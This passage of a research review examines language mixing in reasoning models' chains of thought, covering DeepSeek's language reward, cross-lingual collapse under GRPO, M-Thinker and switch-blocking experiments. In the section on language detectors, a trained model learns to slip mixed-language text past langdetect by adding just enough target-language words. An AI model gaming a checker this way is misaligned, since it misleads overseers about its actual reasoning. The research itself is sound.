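| Correct, all in English | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Correct, 80% in English | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Correct, all in Chinese | 1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, all in English | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, 80% in English | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A correct solution with even a little English gets a higher reward than any wrong one, so accuracy still matters most. But a correct solution written entirely in Chinese gets no more reward than a wrong one in English.

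The model learns from how each response's total reward compares with the rest of the group. Suppose that in the earlier group of 16, the two correct responses with Chinese sentences are 80% in English and all the others are entirely in English. The four correct responses in English then have an advantage of about 1.43, the two mixed ones 0.99, and the ten wrong ones −0.77. The update still reinforces the Chinese sentences, but less than it did without the language reward.

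The language reward has a much stronger effect when the model solves a problem every time. Suppose that all 16 responses are correct, 15 are entirely in English and one is 80% in English. With the accuracy reward alone, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. With the language reward, the mixed response has an advantage of −3.87 and the others +0.26. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the mixed response would still get −3.87 if it were 99% in English, and training would make a correct solution less likely because of a few foreign words.

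The reverse happens when every response is wrong. If half are entirely in English and half are 80% in English, the all-English responses get an advantage of +1, and training makes those wrong answers more likely. So the language reward can change a model most on problems where the accuracy reward gives it nothing to learn from.

The reward also measures only a small part of readability. For an English question, a chain of thought that repeats one English word a thousand times would get the full score, as would one that gives ordinary English words private meanings. Language mixing is the only common kind of nonstandard text that the reward directly discourages. Readability scores for R1 have since been disputed, partly because the servers running the model caused some of the unreadable output.

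### What the reward cost

To find out what the language reward did, DeepSeek ran an ablation, training a model with RL once with the reward and once without it. It used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a much smaller model that it had made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning data from the R1 project. The charts show both runs over about 5,000 steps.

Language consistency gradually got worse without the reward but stayed stable with it. DeepSeek reports that the model trained with the reward had comparable results on AIME and slightly worse results on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The consistency chart runs only from 0.86 to 1.00, so even the model trained without the reward seems to have kept at least 86% of its words in the target language. The coding chart runs from 38% to 50%, so the two runs were never more than 12 percentage points apart.

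These results suggest but do not establish that language mixing helps the model reason. Coding scores fell when the reward suppressed mixing, so the model may have been using the second language for something it could not do as well in the first. The gradual loss of language consistency also seems to support this explanation, because GRPO should not steadily reinforce a habit that does not affect correctness.

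But adding almost any second objective can make a model worse at the first. The calculations above show that a language reward can discourage correct solutions and encourage wrong ones, whether or not switching languages is useful. DeepSeek saw a larger conflict of this kind when it trained with a reward model for helpfulness. The reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, the programming contest site, got worse. Flaws in that reward model probably caused the decline, so the two cases are not the same, but the decline had nothing to do with language mixing.

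A better test would include a third run with a reward of the same size for an irrelevant property, such as the share of words with an even number of letters. If coding scores fell by the same amount, the loss would be due to adding another objective. If they fell by less, it would be more plausible that the second language had been useful.

The gradual loss of consistency is also only weak evidence that mixing helps. DeepSeek had filtered mixed-language reasoning out of the data used to fine-tune this model, so it probably began RL with a score close to the maximum of 1.00, and even random changes in its language use would mostly lower that score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had also learned a good deal of both Chinese and English in pretraining, so a tendency to switch between them could have come back once SFT ended.

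The language reward may have lowered coding scores because programming vocabulary is largely English. A chain of thought in Chinese still needs to include the names of functions, variables and libraries, and if the reward counts those as words outside the target language, it penalizes the model for using the correct terms. Mathematics depends less on English vocabulary, which would fit the finding that AIME scores hardly changed. This is speculation, but DeepSeek could check it by reporting results for Chinese and English prompts separately.

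The difference was small, and a single pair of runs can't show how much scores would vary between runs with identical settings. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so solving one more would raise the score by 3.3 points. The ablation also used only one model, which had already learned to reason by imitating a larger one, so it is a poor guide to what would have happened if DeepSeek had used the same reward on R1-Zero.

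The scores of the two full-size models give little support to the idea that good reasoning requires language mixing. R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME 2024 (79.8% against 77.9%) and much higher on Codeforces, where it outperformed 96.3% of human participants against 80.4% for R1-Zero. R1-Zero scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (75.8% against 71.5%). ARC Prize scored R1 at 15% and R1-Zero at 14% on its puzzles. R1 had much more training of other kinds, so these figures can't isolate the effect of language, but they do show that DeepSeek could make a more readable model without a general loss of ability.

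The ablation therefore shows that the reward keeps a model's language consistent, and suggests that it reduces performance only slightly. It provides almost no evidence about whether the switches were useful. To test that, researchers need to block or force switches while a model is reasoning and compare the answers.

### Early reports about o1

In early January 2025, about two weeks before DeepSeek released R1, users noticed Chinese in the reasoning that ChatGPT displayed for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. In a post that Gizmodo quoted, Rishab Jain asked, "Why did o1 pro randomly start thinking in Chinese?" He had sent at least five messages in the conversation, none in Chinese.

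Ted Xiao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested in a post quoted by TechSpot that the cause was the training data. He argued that AI labs buy expert reasoning data from outside labeling companies, many of them in China, so the models could have picked up Chinese from examples written there.

This is plausible for o1, but R1-Zero mixed languages even though it had no SFT stage in which labelers' solutions could have taught it to switch. Gizmodo also reported that o1 displayed text in what seemed to be several other languages, which the use of Chinese labeling companies would not obviously explain.

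Others suggested that the model was choosing the most efficient language. Chinese can express some ideas in fewer tokens than English, depending on how the model divides text. Tiezhen Wang, an engineer at Hugging Face, compared the model's behavior to his own habits in remarks to TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's AI Reasoning Model 'Thinks' In Chinese Sometimes* (2025). He said he prefers to do math in Chinese because each digit is a single syllable, but switches to English for topics such as unconscious bias because he first learned about them in English.

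A language model processes tokens rather than syllables, so the comparison with a person doing mental arithmetic holds only if the Chinese text also uses fewer tokens. Even then, training would have to favor brevity. R1-Zero's reward did not favor short responses, apart from the limit on maximum length, and its chains of thought grew much longer during training. Efficiency is therefore an unlikely explanation for R1-Zero's mixing, although OpenAI may have rewarded o1 differently.

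Wang's second example fits the evidence better. A model may switch because it has learned to associate a topic or type of problem with a particular language, even if the switch saves no tokens. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, similarly told TechCrunch that a model does not know that languages are different: "It's all just text to it." On this view, a Chinese phrase can follow an English one whenever the model has learned that it is a likely continuation.

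Nobody outside OpenAI could test these explanations on o1. OpenAI showed users only a model-written summary of the chain of thought, so some of the Chinese may have come from the summary. Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI told TechCrunch that such claims about a deployed system are "impossible to back up" because the models are so opaque. OpenAI did not immediately offer an explanation.

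## Training in Korean, Ukrainian and Chinese: when reasoning moves to English

Researchers outside OpenAI could not test why o1 switched languages, but they can train small open models and track the language of every response. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, using GRPO on math problems translated into Chinese, Korean, Ukrainian, Thai and Japanese. They use the term "cross-lingual collapse" for what happened in 7 of their 15 main runs, where the chain of thought moved almost entirely into English although the prompts were never in English.

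### Questions in one language, reasoning in another

Park and colleagues started from three small models that already followed instructions. OLMo 2 (1 billion parameters) was trained mostly on English text, while Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) were more multilingual. GPT-4o translated the training problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade school word problems. Only correct answers earned a reward. To measure language use, the researchers removed formulas and calculated the share of words in each script. The table gives results on GSM8K test problems before and after training.

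| Prompt language | Model | Words in that language (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Chinese | OLMo 2 | 75.8 → 0.3 | 25.5 → 59.8 |
| Chinese | Llama 3.2 | 95.5 → 94.1 | 62.0 → 69.4 |
| Chinese | Qwen2.5 | 92.3 → 92.9 | 62.1 → 63.4 |
| Korean | OLMo 2 | 93.7 → 14.3 | 6.6 → 46.5 |
| Korean | Llama 3.2 | 90.5 → 82.4 | 46.8 → 61.3 |
| Korean | Qwen2.5 | 96.7 → 94.3 | 38.7 → 42.2 |
| Ukrainian | OLMo 2 | 75.8 → 0.3 | 7.4 → 45.2 |
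| Ukrainian | Llama 3.2 | 82.9 → 0.3 | 53.8 → 70.9 |
| Ukrainian | Qwen2.5 | 98.8 → 99.3 | 34.8 → 39.7 |

Llama switched abruptly from Ukrainian to English between about steps 100 and 250, and its accuracy rose sharply over the same period. On one problem, the model reasoned in Ukrainian and got the wrong answer at step 100, then reasoned in English and got the right one at step 200.

OLMo 2 moved to English in all five languages. Llama and Qwen kept Chinese and Japanese, which are well represented in pretraining data, but differed on scarcer languages. Llama lost Ukrainian and mostly kept Thai, while Qwen kept Ukrainian and lost Thai. Qwen's share of Thai words fell from 87.2% to 8.3% while its accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.3%. The amount of text available in a language is therefore only a rough guide to whether a model will abandon it. Model size made less difference. A 7-billion-parameter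 OLMo 2 also abandoned Chinese and Korean, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama kept both above 90%.

Much of the gain in accuracy seems to come from the model learning to solve problems asked in Chinese that it could already solve when they were asked in English. Before training on Chinese problems, the larger OLMo 2 solved 46.4% of the test problems in both languages and another 35.8% only in English. After training, it solved 79.7% in both and 9.9% only in English.

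Harder problems can cause an otherwise stable model to switch to English. After 2,000 training steps on GSM8K alone, 94% of the words Qwen used were still Korean. When Park and colleagues added a set of harder problems, also in Korean, the share fell to 14.5%, and on MATH500, a test of competition problems, it fell to 2.1%. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 27.1% to 46.7%, though some of that gain may come from practicing on harder problems. The switch makes sense if Qwen solves easy problems about equally well in either language and hard ones much better in English.

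### Why the direction of the switch matters

English dominates the pretraining data of most open models. If RL amplifies what a model already does, reasoning should move toward English, as it did in every collapse. The novelty view doesn't predict that direction. Before RL, 16% of the words in Llama's answers to Ukrainian questions were already English, so RL did not have to introduce the language.

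The direction of the shift alone can't explain why the models moved to English, because English was both the most common language in training and the one in which they were best at math. These two factors probably work together, because GRPO can only reward a language that already appears in some responses, and will steadily favor it only if those responses succeed more often than others.

A rough calculation shows how this could produce a sudden switch. Suppose a model solves 54% of problems when it reasons in Ukrainian and 71% when it reasons in English, which are about Llama's accuracies before and after the switch. If one response in 16 is in English, English makes up about 8% of the correct responses and 4% of the wrong ones. The net push toward English is proportional to the difference, 4 percentage points. Once half the responses are in English, it makes up 57% of the correct responses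 and 39% of the wrong ones, a difference of 18 points. English therefore spreads slowly at first and then much faster, even though its advantage in accuracy stays the same.

The best evidence that the switch depended on the model's existing behavior is that it largely disappeared when sampling was less random. Park and colleagues repeated the Ukrainian run, but when the model wrote its training responses, they excluded the least likely tokens, which together made up 20% of the probability at each point. The final model used 82% Ukrainian words, compared with 0.3% in the original run. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 had nearly the same effect. Neither change affected the reward. The likely explanation is that full English solutions were rare at first, and with less random sampling the model seldom or never wrote one for GRPO to reinforce.

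Researchers who want to move a model in the other direction face the same constraint. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models with prompts in 11 languages and rewarded reasoning either in English or in the language of the prompt. They rewarded reasoning in the prompt's language only if at least 2.5% of the model's initial chains of thought were in that language. Qwen3's base models consistently met this threshold, but most of the Qwen3 models with further training met it only for Chinese. In that model family, later training seems to have removed the base models' tendency to reason in the prompt's language.

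### The cost of staying in Ukrainian

Park and colleagues tried three ways of keeping Llama's reasoning in Ukrainian. The first was a reward like DeepSeek's, proportional to the share of Ukrainian words, but with half the weight of the accuracy reward. The second was a fixed bonus for responses that were at least half Ukrainian. The third left the reward unchanged and resampled any response that was at least half English.

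| Training method | Ukrainian words (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before RL | 82.9 | 53.8 |
| Accuracy reward only | 0.3 | 70.9 |
| Reward for share of Ukrainian | 81.6 | 62.5 |
| Bonus for mostly Ukrainian | 85.0 | 62.1 |
| Replacing English responses | 88.0 | 63.8 |

All three methods kept the reasoning in Ukrainian, but the model's accuracy improved only about half as much as it did without them. In DeepSeek's ablation, the small drop in coding scores could have come from adding any second objective. Replacing English responses adds no objective, yet it reduced the accuracy gain here about as much as the two rewards did. Most of the reduction in this case therefore probably came from losing access to English reasoning.

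The gap between languages can be large even without further RL. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) made models reason in a chosen language by writing the first sentence of the chain of thought. For Qwen3-14B on Swahili questions, this raised the share of reasoning in Swahili from 2% to 96% and cut accuracy on a general knowledge test from 48% to 24%. On Korean questions, accuracy fell only from 69% to 62%. According to *LANG* (2026), having Qwen2.5-3B restate the question in its original language before reasoning raised its language consistency from 23.3% to 85.1% but lowered accuracy by 11.3%.

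With longer training, reasoning in the prompt's language usually lowers scores less. In Dobler and colleagues' runs, models rewarded for reasoning in English scored an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points higher, depending on the model, than those rewarded for using the prompt's language. Both groups had a language reward of the same size, so this comparison isolates the choice of language better than a comparison with unrewarded runs would. The gap was much wider for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, German, Chinese or Japanese. However, each setting had only one run, and a few combinations of model and language failed badly. One small Gemma model, rewarded for reasoning in Swahili, became worse at easy math than before training.

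The design of the reward also matters. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) compares two RL runs from the same multilingual starting point. The run rewarded only for correctness reached 60.5% accuracy, and the one also rewarded for using the target language reached 60.1%. The second run at first added the language reward to the accuracy reward, as DeepSeek did. During that phase, 44% to 82% of the reward went to wrong answers. The run then switched to a gated reward, which gives credit for language only when the answer is correct.

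### M-Thinker's stricter reward

*Think Natively* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces M-Thinker, a set of models meant to achieve both accurate reasoning and near-perfect language consistency. The main versions start from the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output. The team trained these models on Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai, and held back five other languages for testing.

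Their language reward is all or nothing. A program called langdetect checks the chain of thought and the final answer separately, and each must contain only the language of the question. A second reward compares the chain of thought with a correct English one that the same model wrote for the same problem. DeepSeek-V3 acts as the judge and estimates what fraction of the key intermediate results in the English version also appear in the other. The total is

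$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the language or format is wrong} \\ R_{\mathrm{accuracy}} \times (1 + R_{\mathrm{English}}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A correct Korean solution that shares 80% of the English version's intermediate results gets a reward of 1.8. A wrong Korean solution gets 0 and a correct English one gets −1, whereas these last two scored the same under DeepSeek's reward.

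Training began with SFT on about 20,000 correct responses from a later version of R1, all in the language of the question. For each round of RL, the researchers sampled eight responses per question and kept questions that the model solved, in the right language, on some attempts but not all. After the first round, they used the improved model to choose new questions and write new English solutions, then trained it again. They tested it on MMATH, a set of 374 problems ranging from moderate to olympiad difficulty. These are the 7B model's results in the five training languages:

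| 7B model | Right language (%) | Correct (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 8.3 | 58.6 | 6.9 |
| RL for accuracy only | 0.0 | 65.9 | 0.0 |
| RL with a small language bonus | 76.0 | 56.6 | 43.1 |
| M-Thinker, first round | 99.2 | 57.2 | 57.0 |
| M-Thinker, second round | 98.3 | 63.7 | 63.3 |

The improvement was similar on PolyMath, a benchmark that gives harder problems more weight. Across ten languages, the 7B model's weighted accuracy rose from 31.8% to 38.1% and its language consistency from 33% to 94%. Consistency was lower in some languages that M-Thinker had not been trained on. On MMATH, 75% of the 7B model's Arabic responses passed the language check, compared with 11% of the 1.5B model's.

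The 2025 preprint of *Think Natively* also tested the full-size R1, which had supplied the SFT examples. R1 answered 72% of the MMATH problems correctly across the ten languages but kept to the language of the question only half the time.

The small bonus in the table gave 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right language, so reasoning in English gets more reward on average if it raises accuracy by more than 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 11 percentage points. Accuracy-only RL led the 1.5B model to reason in English and made it 18 points more accurate than RL with the strict language reward alone. With the small bonus, none of its responses in the training languages passed the language check. For the 7B model, the accuracy gap was about 10 points, and 76% of responses passed with the small bonus. The calculation fits both results, though it is rough because it uses test scores instead of accuracy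 during training.

The bonus failed in Korean and Arabic, the two languages that the 7B model used least. After SFT, only 0.6% of its Korean responses passed the check, and after RL with the bonus none did. Arabic, which was not a training language, stayed at about 2%. Thai started only slightly higher, at 4.1%, but rose to 90%. The strict reward raised Korean to 98.7%, so a strong enough reward can overcome a very low starting rate.

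After SFT, none of the 1.5B model's roughly 1,500 Korean test responses passed the check, but 98% did after one round of RL with the full M-Thinker reward. The model may already have been able to reason in Korean before RL despite the 0% pass rate, because the SFT data had included Korean reasoning and the check rejects responses that are only partly in Korean. It may also have learned from the other four languages to reason in whatever language the question uses.

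### How much M-Thinker relies on English

M-Thinker narrows the accuracy gap but does not close it. In the training languages, the 7B model after two rounds of RL was 2.3 points behind the model trained only for accuracy, and the 1.5B model was 7.3 points behind. This comparison favors M-Thinker, because the accuracy-only models had just one round. After one round each, the gaps were 8.8 and 14.4 points.

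The reward for comparison with English reasoning accounts for only a small part of M-Thinker's accuracy. After one round of training, the 1.5B model scored 35.6% with this reward and 31.7% without it. For the 7B model, the difference was 1.6 points. A second round added about 7 points for each model, but it also used the reward, so how much of that gain came from the reward is unknown. M-Thinker also relied on a much larger model for its SFT examples and on DeepSeek-V3 to judge its reasoning.

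M-Thinker training worked less well on a model that was already good at reasoning in English. Qwen3-4B-Thinking answered 77.5% of problems in the training languages correctly but never reasoned in the question's language. After one round of training, it used the question's language 99.7% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 71.6%. Zhang, Liang and colleagues suggest that the original model translated each question into English, solved it in English and translated the answer back, and that their training disrupted this process.

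Moving gradually from English to the target language may reduce the loss of accuracy. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on English solutions with 30% of the steps translated into the target language. During RL, they raised the share of steps that had to be in that language from 10% to 95%. Their 8B model averaged about 38% on MMATH across five languages, with at least 95% of its steps in the right language. A model trained only for accuracy averaged 40%. The method doesn't need a larger model as a judge, but it also relies on English reasoning, which is the source of the translated steps.

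### What language detectors miss

When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained their own version of M-Thinker, it learned to get mixed-language text past the language detector langdetect. One chain of thought combined Thai with Chinese characters and English phrases such as "up to number less than 2010". The researchers suspect that the model used English and Chinese to match the English solution's intermediate results, and included just enough Thai to pass the language check. The share of responses that were both correct and in the right language was 38.2% when 80% of the steps had to be in that language, but 22.9% when 95% did.

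Zhang, Liang and colleagues consider langdetect reliable enough, but human checks support this only for their 7B model. People who read 20 of its responses in each of ten languages found language switching in only 7%. For the 1.5B model, they found it in 29% of responses overall, including 55% of those in Thai and 45% of those in Korean. Langdetect had classified more than 98% of that model's test responses in each of these two languages as being in the correct language. It can easily miss a few foreign words because it gives a single result for a long response.

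Counting words by script, as Park and colleagues did, catches short switches but can't distinguish languages that share an alphabet. Russian and Ukrainian both use Cyrillic, so a model that answered a Ukrainian question in Russian would score well. This makes the 99.3% for Qwen in Ukrainian less certain than it looks. The method has the same problem with Japanese, which uses many Chinese characters. Llama's switch to English is a safer finding, since Cyrillic and Latin letters are easy to tell apart.

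The opposite error is to penalize foreign words that belong in the text. One Chinese solution in Park and colleagues' examples refers to Dijkstra's algorithm, and counting by script classifies the name as English. In another example, the model uses English headings such as "Initial Investment" in a Korean solution that calculates when a lemon tree will become profitable. The solution would lose part of a proportional reward, even though a Korean reader could follow it easily.

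If the reward counts formulas as words, their letters can be mistaken for English. Most developers therefore remove formulas first, but a long derivation may then have only a few words left to judge. Wang, Liu and colleagues exclude steps that contain only mathematics, so the language assigned to a mostly algebraic solution can depend on two or three short sentences.

Some language rewards apply only to the final answer, so they give a model no direct incentive to stop reasoning in English. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) reports that CURE-Med, a medical model trained in 13 languages, uses this kind of reward.

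Even a perfect language detector would miss bad prose in the right language. Wang, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4B model on reasoning in several languages. On one set of Japanese math problems, 96.1% of the model's reasoning steps were in Japanese, but it solved only 0.6% of the problems, largely because it kept repeating itself. Their own method uses a separate penalty for repetition. A program can detect repetition far more easily than it can detect words used with a private meaning.

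## Experiments on whether switching languages helps

The small drop in coding scores in DeepSeek's ablation could mean that switching languages helps a model reason, or only that adding a second reward interfered with training. Researchers have since looked for more direct evidence. Some compare chains of thought that switch languages with ones that don't, while others block or force switches and check whether the answers change.

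Comparing responses that switch languages with those that don't can mislead, because models both switch more and make more errors on hard problems. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, whether or not it switches, and that it switches on 10 of 100 easy problems and 60 of 100 hard ones. It is then right in 33 of the 70 responses with a switch (47%) and 97 of the 130 without one (75%). This gap makes switching look harmful, even though it has no effect on accuracy in this example.

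Comparing responses to the same problem removes that distortion, but a model may also switch languages because its solution is already going wrong. An intervention avoids this by changing the language while keeping the problem and the model the same. But blocking a switch forces the model to write something it otherwise wouldn't have, which may itself hurt performance.

### Where models switch

Wang and colleagues studied language mixing in 12 reasoning models, including R1, its smaller distilled versions and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. One test used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The puzzles had seven levels of difficulty, from two characters to eight. A second test covered 18 academic subjects in 15 languages.

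The models mixed languages least when the prompt was in English or Chinese. For the 70B distilled version of R1, average language entropy was 0.01 on English puzzles and 0.12 on Chinese ones, compared with 0.43 on French and 0.51 on Arabic. Its reasoning about Arabic puzzles contained Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese. Final answers were mostly in the language of the prompt.

Mixing also increased with difficulty. The same model's entropy was 0.11 on elementary mathematics, 0.32 on high school mathematics and 0.39 on college mathematics. Its accuracy on Arabic puzzles fell from 59% with two characters to 16% with eight, so the confound in the example above is real. Science and mathematics produced more mixing than other subjects of similar difficulty, though part of that gap may come from the language detector, which often has low confidence on lines that are mostly symbols.

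*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) examines QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team. On Chinese versions of the MATH500 problems, the model switched languages 7.2 times per problem on average, but only 4.3% of its tokens were not Chinese. Many switches were a single word or phrase, such as "undefined" in a Chinese sentence, which takes one token where the Chinese equivalents take two. Others were technical names such as "Pythagorean identity" or stock phrases such as "wait a minute", which the model may have picked up from fine-tuning examples. Sometimes the model got stuck and switched entirely to English, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

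### The stage of training at which mixing appears

Li and colleagues also counted switches in models from successive stages of training. These are their results for the Chinese problems:

| Model | Training | Problems with a switch (%) | Tokens not in Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining only | 14.8 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT and human feedback | 8.8 | 0.23 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes RLVR | 77.4 | 4.28 |
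| QwQ-32B | Includes RLVR | 29.2 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Pretraining only | 32.2 | 2.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | SFT and human feedback | 8.4 | 0.08 |
| R1-Zero | RLVR only | 10.9 | 0.82 |
| R1 | SFT and RLVR | 27.1 | 0.38 |

Li and colleagues conclude that RLVR is the stage that triggers mixing, but they call this preliminary because QwQ's training had other stages too. The Qwen models fit the conclusion, and the DeepSeek models fit it less well. R1-Zero, the only one that went straight from pretraining to RL, switched languages on a third as many problems as its base model.

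Li and colleagues set V3-Base aside because it often rambled off topic. They suspect that R1-Zero's figure is low because they always took the most likely token. This is plausible, since less random sampling kept Llama's reasoning in Ukrainian in Park and colleagues' experiments. R1-Zero switched less often than R1 but stayed in the other language longer, so more of its text was not in Chinese. In any case, both base models already mixed languages, which favors the amplification explanation.

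Li and colleagues tracked language mixing during RL by testing checkpoints from a run that started with the 1.5B distilled version of R1. On English problems, the share of responses containing a language switch rose from 25% to 66% by step 400 and reached 100% by step 1,800. At first, mixed responses scored higher than single-language ones (0.44 against 0.28 before RL, and 0.68 against 0.44 at step 800). GRPO makes a pattern more common when responses containing it score higher than those without it.

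This is the most direct evidence that RL rewarded mixing, but it is weak. By step 1,200, single-language responses scored higher than mixed ones (0.61 against 0.56), yet mixing kept spreading. The percentages suggest about 64 responses per checkpoint, which would mean only nine were in a single language at that step. The starting rate of 25% is also odd, since two larger distilled versions of R1 did not switch languages on any English problem.

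### Blocking a script or a language

Researchers can block a language by removing its tokens from those a model can choose, a method called constrained decoding. Wang and colleagues blocked whole writing systems, because many languages share tokens in the Latin alphabet. They restricted only the chain of thought and let the model write its final answer freely. The table gives accuracy on the logic puzzles, averaged over the 14B, 32B and 70B distilled versions of R1.

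| Prompt language | No restriction (%) | Prompt's script only (%) | Latin only (%) | Chinese characters only (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Arabic | 31 | 29 | 45 | 41 |
| Hindi | 35 | 5 | 59 | 39 |
| Japanese | 32 | 33 | 53 | 31 |
| English | 83 | 82 | 82 | 57 |
| French | 70 | 71 | 71 | 51 |
| Chinese | 66 | 65 | 56 | 65 |

Reasoning in Latin script, which probably means English, worked much better than reasoning in the prompt's own script for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Some of the gain may come from more responses reaching an answer. About a quarter of the 70B model's unrestricted responses to Hindi puzzles never reached one and were counted as wrong.

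This is good evidence that the language of reasoning matters, but it does little to show that mixing languages helps. Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters gave 57% on Hindi and 45% on Japanese, no better than Latin alone. The unrestricted models would have done better reasoning entirely in English, which they were free to do, so their natural mixing was far from optimal.

In one contrary result, the 32B model solved 81% of Arabic puzzles when it could use both Arabic and Chinese characters, compared with 37% for Arabic alone and 45% for Chinese alone. Neither of the other two models came close to this, so it may be specific to that model.

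Li and colleagues found a clearer drop in accuracy when they blocked English on the Chinese MATH500 problems. QwQ-32B-Preview's score fell by 5.6 percentage points from about 91% (p = 0.0017). But on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, the model did better with English blocked. Li and colleagues suggest that it had been trained on such problems mostly in Chinese but switched to English anyway, a habit that usually helps.

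In Wang and colleagues' experiment, restricting the models to Chinese characters on Chinese puzzles lowered their score by just one point. The difference may be due to how often the restriction took effect. QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages on 77% of Chinese problems, while distilled versions of R1 did so on fewer than a quarter in the same test. Logic puzzles also need less technical vocabulary than competition mathematics.

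Blocking a switch forces the model to continue with less probable text, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this alone may lower accuracy. They could estimate this effect by blocking an equal number of ordinary Chinese words and making the model use synonyms.

### English in the intermediate layers

The logit lens converts a language model's state at an intermediate layer into the token the model would produce if processing stopped there. When Wang and colleagues applied this method to the 70B model on Hindi puzzles, the intermediate layers mostly gave tokens in Latin script, and Hindi script appeared only in the final layers.

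On harder puzzles, Latin script became more common in both the models' layers and their written reasoning. For Arabic and Hindi prompts in three models, the correlations between the two ranged from 0.72 to 0.996. Wang and colleagues infer that language mixing reflects the model's internal preference for certain scripts.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because each uses only seven difficulty levels and any two things that rise with difficulty will be correlated. Testing the inference would require changing the internal states and seeing whether the written language changed too.

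The preference for English is better established. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that internal states for widely used languages resemble those for English more closely than states for less common languages do. Wang and colleagues also cite Wendler and colleagues (2024), who found, before reasoning models of this kind existed, that Llama models relied on English internally. RL therefore did not need to create a preference for English, though this doesn't explain why some models switch to Chinese.

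### A probe that permits or blocks switches

Li and colleagues built a program to tell helpful language switches from harmful ones in QwQ-32B-Preview's reasoning. If both kinds exist, such a program should improve the model's answers. They let the model solve a problem, then went back to each switch and had the model continue without it. They also forced switches at points where the model could plausibly have continued in either Chinese or English. A switch counted as beneficial if the answer was right only with it, harmful if the answer was right only without it, and neutral if it made no difference.

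On Gaokao Cloze, about 76% of the 2,670 labeled switches were neutral, 14% were beneficial and 10% were harmful. The last two figures may overstate how much switches matter, since changing one word early in a long solution can alter the answer by chance.

Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a small neural network that predicts the label from the model's internal activations at five layers. The probe also takes as input the direction of the switch, whether it was natural or forced, and how uncertain the model was about which language to use. While the model writes, the probe blocks natural switches it predicts will be harmful and forces switches it predicts will be beneficial.

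The probe raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 points on Gaokao Cloze across five random splits of the problems into training and test sets. About two-thirds of its interventions on Gaokao Cloze pushed the model toward English, so it was not simply keeping the model in its better language.

The gains are small given the size of the tests. A fifth of Gaokao Cloze is about 24 problems, so 2.9 points is less than one extra correct answer per test set. Li and colleagues also scored the probe's decisions directly, adding a point for each switch it handled correctly and subtracting one for each beneficial switch it blocked or harmful one it forced. On Gaokao Cloze the average score was 0.00014, with a standard deviation of 0.0040 across the five divisions. The larger accuracy gain came on the test where the probe's decisions had almost no net benefit, which suggests that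 luck played a large part. The MATH500 result is more convincing, with an average score of 0.0056 and a standard deviation of 0.0029.

### Dense switching and wrong answers

Lin and Jurgens examined which kinds of switching correlate with correct answers. Their statistical model gives each question its own baseline difficulty and adjusts for the reasoning model, the dataset and the prompt language. This removes much of the distortion caused by hard problems, but it can't show whether a model switched because its reasoning was already going wrong.

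Two of their measures are easy to confuse. Density is the chance that the next word is in a different language from the current one:

$$I = \frac{\text{number of switches}}{\text{number of words} - 1}$$

Evenness measures how equally the languages share the text, regardless of order. If a model writes 50 words of Hindi and then 50 of English, the mix is perfectly even but has a density of only 0.01. Alternating the languages at every word would raise the density to 1 without changing the evenness.

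Lin and Jurgens found no significant relationship between density and accuracy in their original collection of chains of thought. They then analyzed 80,532 responses in seven languages, including Hindi and Yoruba, from three models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them. In these responses, dense switching was associated with lower accuracy and an even mix of languages with higher accuracy. The effect of density was modest. An increase of one standard deviation lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 10%, which would reduce a model's accuracy from 50% to about 47.5%. Reasoning mainly in English instead of the prompt's language was more strongly associated with accuracy, equivalent to an increase from 50% to about 61%.

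Responses also tended to be correct when the switched words had the right meaning, but results were slightly worse when the switches were smoothly integrated. Another language model rated both qualities and may have rated word choice higher when the reasoning was sound, so these associations don't show that better word choice improves reasoning.

### Teaching models to switch

Lin and Jurgens tested the effect of switching by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-reasoning and the 8B distilled version of R1 on six kinds of examples, with about a million tokens per language for each kind. One kind contained reasoning in which a stronger model had switched languages naturally. Another had random switches, made by translating half the steps of an English solution. Others contained reasoning in one language, or only translations into English with no reasoning.

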